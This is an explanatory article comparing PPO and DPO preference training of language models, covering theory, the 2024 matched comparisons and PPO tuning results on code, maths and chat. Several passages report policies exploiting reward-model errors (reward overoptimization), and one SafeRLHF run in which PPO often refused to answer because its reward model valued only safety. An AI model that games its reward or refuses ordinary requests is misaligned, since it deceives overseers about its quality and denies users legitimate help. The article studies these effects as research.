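# PPO against DPO under matched conditions: results on code, mathematics and chat

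## How PPO and DPO work, and what was believed at the start of 2024

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements of which answers are better. Developers use them late in training, once the model can answer questions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. With PPO, the older method, the model writes new answers throughout training, a second model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DPO, which appeared in 2023, trains the language model directly on a stock of answers that people or other models have already compared, so it needs neither the scoring model nor new answers.

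DPO is far simpler to run than PPO and needs far less compute, so it matters whether it works as well. In 2024 two teams compared the methods using the same starting models and the same labelled data. Xu, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested chat and competitive programming in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI covered a wider range of skills in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and released their models as Tulu 2.5. Both teams found that well-tuned PPO performed better. Other researchers then investigated whether the lead came from PPO itself or from training on newly generated answers.

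### From example answers to a reward model

A language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

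Both methods begin with an *SFT model*, which has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write one. So developers have the SFT model produce two answers to a prompt and ask an annotator to mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, which gives a *preference pair*. The answers may also come from other models, and a language model or the up-votes on a web forum may replace the annotator.

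A pair records an order and nothing about the size of the gap. To get from orders to scores, both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

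Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

A *reward model* is a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score for an answer. Its training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, that means minimising

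$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round it is 1.31.

### The objective that PPO and DPO share

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those in its training data, and a policy that moves far enough away will find answers that it overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for drifting from it:

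$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. At $\beta=0.1$, if the policy makes an answer twice as probable as the reference model does, the penalty lowers the reward for that answer by $0.1\times\log 2$, or about 0.07 points. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

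### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that experience. For a language model, each token counts as an action and each answer as a complete game.

Each PPO step begins with the policy generating an answer to every prompt in a batch. The reward model then scores each finished answer, and the algorithm assigns that score to the last token. Every token, including the last, also incurs a KL penalty of $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's.

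An answer's score doesn't show which tokens earned it, and a score of 1.2 is excellent on a hard prompt but disappointing on an easy one. PPO therefore trains another network, the *value model*, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* of a token is the reward that followed minus this prediction. Suppose the answer scores 1.2, the KL penalties from this token onward add up to 0.2, and the value model had predicted 0.6. The reward that followed is 1.0 and the advantage is +0.4, so PPO raises the token's probability. Xu and colleagues' settings amount to this subtraction, while Ivison and colleagues blended in the value model's predictions at later tokens, which makes the estimate less noisy.

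Then comes the update. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon=0.2$. Take a token with a positive advantage that had probability 0.20 when the policy wrote it. Raising it to 0.24 improves the objective, and beyond 0.24 there is nothing more to gain, so the push stops. For a token with a negative advantage the push stops at 0.16. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through every combination of sign and ratio and points out that the clip switches off the update only where the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. A good token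 that has accidentally become less probable still gets the full correction.

In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clip limits how far the policy moves during the updates on each batch, whereas the KL penalty limits its total drift from the reference model over the whole run. The clip has an effect only when the policy makes several updates on one batch. Xu and colleagues made four updates on each batch of 512 answers, while Ivison and colleagues by default made one, so the clip had little effect in their runs.

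PPO is computationally heavy because it uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value model) and the policy has to generate every answer token by token. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, generation took more than 95% of the training time.

### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the observation that the shared objective has an exact solution on paper. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference model according to reward:

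$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns it, for any policy $\pi$, into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. A smaller $\beta$ makes this policy favor higher-scoring answers more strongly. If one answer scores 0.1 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times the ratio under the reference model when $\beta=0.1$, but only about 1.1 times when $\beta=1$.

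As a recipe the formula is useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards instead and expressed the reward through the optimal policy. Write $q^*(y)$ for the probability of an answer under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log q^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training standing in for $\pi^*$. If $q(y)$ is the same ratio for that policy, the loss for one pair is

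$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q(y_c)-\beta\log q(y_r)\big)$$

DPO still trains a reward model, but that model is now the policy itself. Its implicit score for an answer is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training.

In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.04 and the rejected one 0.06. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Some steps later, the policy gives the chosen answer 0.06 and the rejected one 0.03, so the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference of their logs is $\log 3$, about 1.10, and multiplying by $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.11. The loss is now $-\log\sigma(0.11)$, or 0.640. Each update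 is weighted by how wrongly the policy still orders the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.47 now, and it would be close to 1 for a pair in badly wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

The loss is also 0.640 if the probability of the chosen answer falls to 0.02 and that of the rejected one to 0.01, since the ratios are then one half and one sixth. The loss has improved even though the chosen answer has become less probable, and 0.07 of probability has moved to answers outside the pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement and describes it as common in DPO training, with poorly understood effects. So the equivalence between DPO and the shared objective holds at the optimum, where the policy orders all possible answers correctly, but a finite set of pairs covers almost none of those answers.

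### Offline, online and iterative training

DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning it trains on answers collected before training began. PPO is *online* because it trains on answers generated by the current policy. Offline data can suffer from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model itself produces. To reduce this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues use answers from the SFT model where possible. For a public dataset whose original SFT model is missing, they first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers, so that its own answers are closer to those in the dataset.

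*Iterative DPO* falls between PPO and DPO. The latest model generates new answers, a reward model or some other judge labels them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. In DPO-Iter, the version Xu and colleagues tested, each round also replaces the reference model with the latest policy. Iterative DPO therefore needs a separate judge, which standard DPO does not.

PPO and offline DPO therefore differ in at least two ways: the rule for updating the policy and how recently the answers were generated. A direct comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. Iterative DPO helps separate them because it uses more recently generated answers but keeps the DPO loss.

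### Scoring the trained models

For chat, researchers mostly report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (a person or a strong model such as GPT-4) prefers one model's answer to another's. For mathematics, they check the final number. For programming, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ generated programs. If a model writes five programs for each of four problems, and 3, 1, 0 and 0 of them are correct, it has solved two of the four problems, so its pass@5 is 50%. Its estimated pass@1 is 20%, the average chance that a single random attempt succeeds. A larger $k$ gives a model that rarely succeeds more chances to solve each problem, so figures with different $k$ are not comparable. Xu and colleagues mostly report pass@5, and Ivison and colleagues pass@10.

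### Opinion before April 2024

The case for DPO rested first on experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of drift from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods pursue the same objective in this experiment, so PPO's shortfall may reflect how well the team had set PPO up as much as any limit of the method.

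The second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, started both methods from the same SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling setting. When the two methods were compared directly, human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned concision and 47% when it did not, so the winner depended on the prompt's wording. DPO's lead was wider on news articles, a kind of text neither model had trained on, at 36% against 26%. For dialogue there was no working PPO model to compare with. The team could not get a publicly available one to beat the base model, so it used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in.

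By Lambert's account, no clearly important model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers discovered that it needed unusually low learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). Zephyr and Tulu 2, two openly released chat models that Lambert worked on, then used it, as did Mixtral-Instruct from the French company Mistral. Ivison and colleagues credit the largest Tulu 2 model with state-of-the-art results on two prominent chat rankings. DPO appealed to groups outside the big companies because it runs like ordinary fine-tuning.

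Xu and colleagues opened their paper with this puzzle. They attributed the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, to PPO, but strong results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. Each record is weak evidence on its own. The companies had larger models, more engineers, and preference data that open groups could not afford (Lambert puts the necessary budgets at $100,000 to $1 million), and any of these could explain a better product. PPO also has many settings that can ruin a run without an obvious sign, so a low academic score might only mean that nobody had tuned it properly.

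### What a matched comparison holds equal

Settling whether PPO or DPO is better requires an experiment in which as little as possible differs apart from the method. The two runs can share a starting model, labelled data, prompts, compute budget and tuning effort. Both 2024 studies matched the starting model and labelled data, which is what a *matched comparison* between PPO and DPO usually means. The match is looser in programming, because automatic tests replace annotators and can label any number of new programs for free.

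Matching the prompts is difficult because DPO can use only those that come with labelled answers, whereas PPO can learn from any prompt, since the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. To remove this difference, Ivison and colleagues gave PPO only the prompts from the preference data in their main comparison. PPO still trained on extra answers that it generated, and they note that the two methods share the same amount of *labelled* data.

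Neither team gave PPO and DPO equal computing. For a model of 13 billion parameters, Ivison and colleagues needed about 9 hours for DPO and three days for PPO, plus roughly 10 hours to train PPO's reward model. Xu and colleagues ran PPO for 16 passes over the programming problems and DPO for one. They stopped DPO early because its programming results got worse during training, so more computing would not necessarily have helped it. Tuning effort has no agreed unit, and in early 2024 it was a leading suspected explanation for PPO's poor results in academic research.

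## April 2024: the argument that DPO is more easily misled by unfamiliar answers

A policy trained with PPO can learn to write strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Xu and colleagues argued that DPO has a worse form of this weakness, even though it has no separate reward model. They supported this with a theorem, a toy experiment and a series of training runs on a safety dataset.

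### The theorem and its counterexample

Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that, for a given preference dataset, every policy PPO can end with also minimises the DPO loss, and that some policies PPO cannot reach minimise it too. The theorem assumes that the reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible and that PPO then finds the exact optimum.

PPO's policies also minimise the DPO loss if the reward model has the lowest possible loss on the pairs. As in the derivation of DPO, the implicit scores of the reward model's optimal policy differ between answers exactly as the reward model's scores do, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit scores would then form a reward model with a loss below the minimum. So if PPO ends with a bad policy by exploiting a flaw in such a reward model, that policy also minimises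 the DPO loss.

To show that DPO's set is larger, Xu and colleagues use a case with no prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The dataset holds a single pair, in which A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of A and B under the trained policy, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{a}{0.5}-\beta\log\frac{b}{0.5}\Big)=\log\Big(1+\big(b/a\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

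| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| PPO's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is above zero. C does not appear in the formula, so a policy that produces C 90% of the time can still have zero loss. PPO would never arrive at this policy, because its KL penalty would include the term $0.9\log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite. PPO computes the penalty on answers the policy generates, whereas DPO uses the reference model only on answers in the dataset.

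### What the counterexample leaves open

The result depends on the zero in the reference model's row. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues proved that a policy can represent any reward model if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, which language models normally do.

Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.01 and A and B 0.495 each, with $\beta=0.1$. The policy that produces C 90% of the time is now PPO's exact optimum for a reward model that scores C 0.61 points above A and B far below both. This reward model fits the data perfectly, because the only pair does not include C. If the reward model can be any function, PPO's set and DPO's set are the same. Any difference between the methods must then come from which solution each one reaches in training.

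The theorem establishes that bad minimisers exist, but it does not address whether DPO training reaches them. In the simplest setting, DPO would not find the one in this example. There, the policy has one adjustable number per answer, and the probabilities come from exponentiating these numbers and dividing by the total. Each DPO update on the pair raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability shrinks from 0.01 towards zero, and DPO approaches the same policy as PPO. In a neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so an update on A and B also moves C, in a direction that the loss does not control. The theorem also favours PPO by assuming an exact optimum, which a real run with noisy estimates and a fixed number of steps only approximates.

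### Whether training finds the bad solutions

Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where the correct answer to each prompt was the one with the same number. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and the randomly generated preference pairs covered only some of the answers to each prompt. Both DPO and PPO's reward model overrated some answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept these answers improbable and learned the correct policy despite its reward model's errors.

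This is better evidence than the counterexample, because the reference model assigned the missing answers a non-negligible probability and ordinary training still went wrong. But it is one illustration with 64 combinations of prompt and answer, and a language model could generalise from its data better or worse than these networks did.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. As the models drifted further from the reference model, their win rate first rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. For DPO, neither the loss nor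 the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly was a good guide to the quality of its summaries. One would expect this if many policies fit the pairs equally well and some of them produce poor summaries. However, the experiment had no PPO runs, and the team notes that the KL penalty alone has not prevented PPO-style training from exploiting reward models either.

### Safety training on Llama 2 7B

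The larger test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of answers in which experts recorded which answer was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. Xu and colleagues merged these judgements into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

The experiments started with Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of example answers. A second starting point, the "safe-tuned" model in the table below, was fine-tuned further on safe answers from SafeRLHF. Two published evaluation models not used in training scored the results. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the model officially released with the dataset, and a lower harm score is better.

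| Method | Starting model | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | Alpaca | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| PPO | Alpaca | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| DPO | Safe-tuned | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| PPO | Safe-tuned | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Safe-tuned | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | Safe-tuned | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
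| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Safe-tuned | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

When training started from the Alpaca model, PPO's safety rate was 44 points higher than DPO's, and DPO made the model less helpful than it had been. Xu and colleagues attributed this to distribution shift, since the Alpaca model's own answers differ from those in SafeRLHF. Starting from the safe-tuned model raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended a similar step, fine-tuning on the chosen answers, for datasets built from another model's answers, so 71.8% is the fairer figure for DPO. Some of the gain may come from imitating safe answers rather than from reducing the shift.

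Xu and colleagues conclude that distribution shift hurts DPO more than PPO, and changing the starting model on programming problems gave the same result. The safety rates are poor evidence for this, because PPO was already near 100% and had little room to improve. The harm score has no such ceiling, and starting from the better model improved it by 2.5 points for DPO but only 0.25 for PPO. Helpfulness, though, improved slightly more for PPO (2.8 points against 2.6).

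Iterative DPO, which also started from the safe-tuned model, was as safe as PPO by the second round, but after four rounds it was still 7.4 points behind PPO from the same starting model on helpfulness. It was also less helpful than ordinary DPO. If unfamiliar answers were the whole problem, fresh ones should have improved both safety and helpfulness. The switch to iterative DPO also replaced the experts' labels with a reward model's, so the gain in safety may not be due to fresh answers alone. Researchers later examined this question in experiments with semi-online DPO.

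### Removing pairs from the dataset

In some SafeRLHF pairs both answers are unsafe, so DPO learns to prefer one unsafe answer to another. Removing these pairs raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness from −1.62 to 2.46. When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs with two safe answers, the safety rate reached 95.8% but helpfulness fell to −2.86. Every remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer, so none compared two safe answers by helpfulness.

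Filtering affected PPO differently. Without the doubly unsafe pairs, its helpfulness rose to 5.88, but its safety rate fell to 92.6%. With both kinds removed, the safety rate was 94.9% and helpfulness fell to −8.04, because the model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only about safety, and that a refusal is always safe. They stress that PPO's safety rate stayed above 92% in every setting. The unfiltered PPO baseline started from the Alpaca model and the unfiltered DPO baseline from the safe-tuned one, so the effect of filtering is easier to judge within each method than between them.

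The same mismatch affects the paper's main SafeRLHF results for Llama 2, which list safety rates of 95.8% for DPO and 99.5% for PPO. That DPO run used the safe-tuned model and the heavily filtered data, while the PPO run used the Alpaca model and all the data. The filtering explains much of DPO's low helpfulness there. When the pairs with two safe answers stayed in, DPO scored 2.46 for helpfulness, above that PPO run's 1.69, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. In these runs DPO was either helpful or safe, while PPO trained on the full dataset was both. On the older Llama 1 7B, PPO was again more helpful than DPO (0.66 against −2.70) and safer (98.6% against 93.1%), and iterative DPO was again the safest, at 100.0%, and unhelpful, at −2.79.

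None of these runs measured how much probability DPO had moved to answers outside the data, so they do not show that the mechanism in the theorem caused the large gap on this dataset.

### Later theory: coverage of the possible answers

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, replied directly to the counterexample. They objected that it lets DPO's implicit scores be wrong by any amount, and that it assumes judges who always prefer A to B, which under the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite difference in score. They then built a version without these assumptions, in which the implicit scores for the two answers that the reference model can produce are almost correct, but slightly too low. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 points multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The remaining probability, about a tenth, goes to the third answer,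 where the KL penalty is again infinite.

From this, Song and colleagues derive a condition on *coverage*, which measures how many times more probable a policy can make an answer than the reference model does. For DPO to have any guarantee, this ratio must be bounded for every policy the model could represent. For PPO, it is enough to bound the ratio for policies within a certain distance of the reference model, because PPO's penalty keeps the policy within that distance. This holds only if the reward model's scores are also bounded. They concede that PPO would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third answer an unlimited score, but note that developers routinely clip or rescale rewards.

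The guarantee for PPO is loose in practice. It limits the KL divergence to twice the largest possible reward divided by $\beta$. Xu and colleagues clipped rewards at 20 and used $\beta=0.1$, which gives a limit of 400. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, DPO's KL divergence was only 45 to 69, so that limit would hardly have restrained it.

The paper tests the idea more practically with a new method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on newly generated answers. These answers need no labels. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO reduced the drift from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. So part of DPO's weakness is that it lacks a check on its own answers, and adding one helps even without new information about which answers are good. HyPO's win rate was still lower than the one other researchers had reported for PPO on the same task.

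DPO sometimes benefits from moving probability to answers outside the dataset. If the best answer is missing from the data, the model can improve only by making that answer more probable. Song and colleagues show that a model which generalises well from the pairs can do this while both answers in each pair become less probable.

### Later theory: policies that cannot fit the preferences

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that DPO training would ever produce the bad policy in Song and colleagues' example. In their own example, the policy exactly minimises the DPO loss with unlimited data, and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability, so unfamiliar answers play no part.

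The three answers have true scores of 3 (best), 2 (middling) and 1 (worst). The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the best, middling and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Almost all the pairs compare the middling answer with the worst one. DPO correctly learns that the middling answer is better and raises $\theta$, but this also makes the best answer less probable. With $\beta=2$, $\theta$ settles near 0.5, which lowers the best answer's probability from 0.33 to 0.19 and the average true score from 2 to 1.88. PPO with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$. DPO would also lower $\theta$ if most pairs had compared the middling answer with the best one, so its result depends on which answers the annotators compared.

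Statisticians call an estimator *misspecified* when it cannot represent the truth. Gopalan and colleagues argue that DPO is normally misspecified, because even a huge model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. How much this matters for a model that large is harder to tell. Their method, AuxDPO, adds correction variables to the DPO loss. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on general preference data, scored 39.3% on a broad knowledge test with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. They did not run PPO, so the experiment does not show how much of PPO's lead misspecification explains.

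In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) ask when such limits should favor PPO or DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy, the two methods perform equally well. If only the policy falls short, PPO does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and giving DPO fresh answers may not close the gap. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the advantage. If both fall short, either method can perform better.

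They expect the policy to be the weaker part more often. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A DPO policy has to turn that score into a probability for every token, and the right probability depends on all the ways the reference model might continue. This also affects how much data each method needs. In a simplified two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features influence the reward, the error after $n$ pairs is on the order of $k\log d/n$ for a reward model and at least $d/n$ for DPO. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are roughly $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constant factors. The reward model's figure assumes an estimator designed to exploit the small number of relevant features, and the guarantee is weaker for a version that is efficient to compute.

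Shi and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model with 774 million parameters, in which they weakened either the policy or the reward model. Reinforcement learning with the true reward beat an online form of DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak.

The April 2024 paper also cites the SafeRLHF results as a case of PPO winning with a perfect reward signal. But PPO's rewards there came from a model trained on the preference pairs, so the results don't show how PPO does with a perfect reward signal. The paper attributes DPO's win on film reviews in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model. That cannot be the full explanation, because DPO also beat PPO there when PPO trained on the classifier's true scores.

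## April to June 2024: how PPO and DPO were tuned

A badly tuned PPO run can leave a model worse than it was before the run. Xu and colleagues measured this on APPS, a collection of competitive programming problems at three levels of difficulty. After supervised fine-tuning, Meta's programming model Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. After training with a baseline version of PPO, it solved only 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the figure to 44.4%. The Tulu 2.5 recipe, published two months later, includes only the advantage normalisation.

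### Why the three changes might help

*Advantage normalisation* rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the programming runs, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the KL penalty, if one program in a batch of ten passes and the value model predicts 0 for all ten, the advantage is +10 for the working program and 0 for the rest, so PPO learns nothing from the failures. If the value model predicts 5 for all ten, the advantages are +5 and −5, and PPO strongly lowers the probability of all nine failures. In both cases, normalisation changes the advantages to +3 for the working program and −0.33 for each of the others. It therefore reduces the harm from a value model whose predictions are all too high or too low by a similar amount.

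A larger batch makes each update less noisy because it averages over more answers. Going from 64 to 512 answers reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.8. The benefit should be greatest when success is rare. If 1% of programs pass, 53% of batches of 64 contain no working program, but only 0.6% of batches of 512 do. In a batch without a success, the advantages differ only because of the KL penalty and the value model's errors. Normalisation can magnify those differences, so it is safer with a large batch.

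The third change replaces the frozen reference model with an exponential moving average of the policy. After each update, the new reference model is a weighted average of the old one and the current policy:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $\eta$ is slightly below 1. With $\eta=0.99$, for example, the reference model trails about 100 updates behind a policy that moves at a steady pace. Xu and colleagues reason that a policy tied to the SFT model cannot move far enough to learn a difficult task. With a moving reference model, the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer holds it near its starting point.

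According to the theoretical part of the paper, PPO's KL penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar answers. Yet the best-performing recipe weakens that protection. Weakening it is less risky in programming, where the reward comes from running the code, than in chat, where the policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes.

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compare the moving reference model to the "target network" of deep Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method that keeps its training targets stable by using a slowly changing copy of a network. They added a moving reference model to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares several answers to one prompt and needs no value model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. They also changed how GRPO estimates the KL penalty, so the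 moving reference model may not account for the whole gain. Based on their analysis, they warn that the gap between the policy and its reference model can oscillate or grow if the learning rate and the KL penalty are together too strong.

### What each change added

Xu and colleagues added the changes one after another and measured the results on three tasks. For chat, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers, and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For programming, they used Code Llama 34B on APPS and the harder CodeContests.

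| Version | HH-RLHF score | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS interview, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
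| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

On introductory problems, normalisation added 20.1 points, the large batch 4.2 and the moving reference model 2.1. Xu and colleagues write that the large batch brought the most significant benefit, but normalisation added more at all three APPS levels. On introductory problems, normalisation only recovered the performance PPO had lost, and the large batch then took PPO past the SFT model. The table does not show what each change would achieve alone, because normalisation was added first, when PPO had the most to recover, and no run used a large batch without it.

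On CodeContests, baseline PPO raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts (pass@10) from 0.9% to 4.3%, but lowered the share solved within a thousand (pass@1,000) from 12.0% to 7.7%. Training can have this effect when it concentrates probability on a narrower range of programs. Small differences in these scores mean little. The percentages are consistent with a set of 117 problems. If so, the drop in pass@10 from 6.8% to 5.1% with a larger batch is a difference of two problems.

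The changes hardly affected chat. Baseline PPO accounted for 0.174 of the total gain of 0.186 over the SFT model. The last change added 0.002, which is too little to interpret, because the paper gives the score for DPO trained on the full dataset as 0.611 in one place and 0.615 in another. The changes probably mattered less in chat than in programming because the chat reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a small batch contains useful comparisons. In programming, most of the signal comes from the few programs that pass.

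Xu and colleagues also tried batch sizes of 64, 128, 256 and 512 with the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and found that results on APPS improved with each increase. The size of the gain is unclear. In their conference slides, they put it at about 10% between 64 and 512, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. In the paper, they warn that a batch size of 64 can make the model worse than the SFT model and cite a score of 33.7% on introductory problems, but they report the same score for the SFT model.

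### The Tulu 2.5 recipe for PPO

Ivison and colleagues also normalised the advantages within each batch, as did all four open-source PPO implementations they compared with their own. The rest of their recipe was quite different from that of Xu and colleagues. They kept the SFT model as a fixed reference model, generated 64 answers at a time and went through the prompts once. The policy's learning rate was $10^{-6}$, a tenth of Xu and colleagues' $10^{-5}$.

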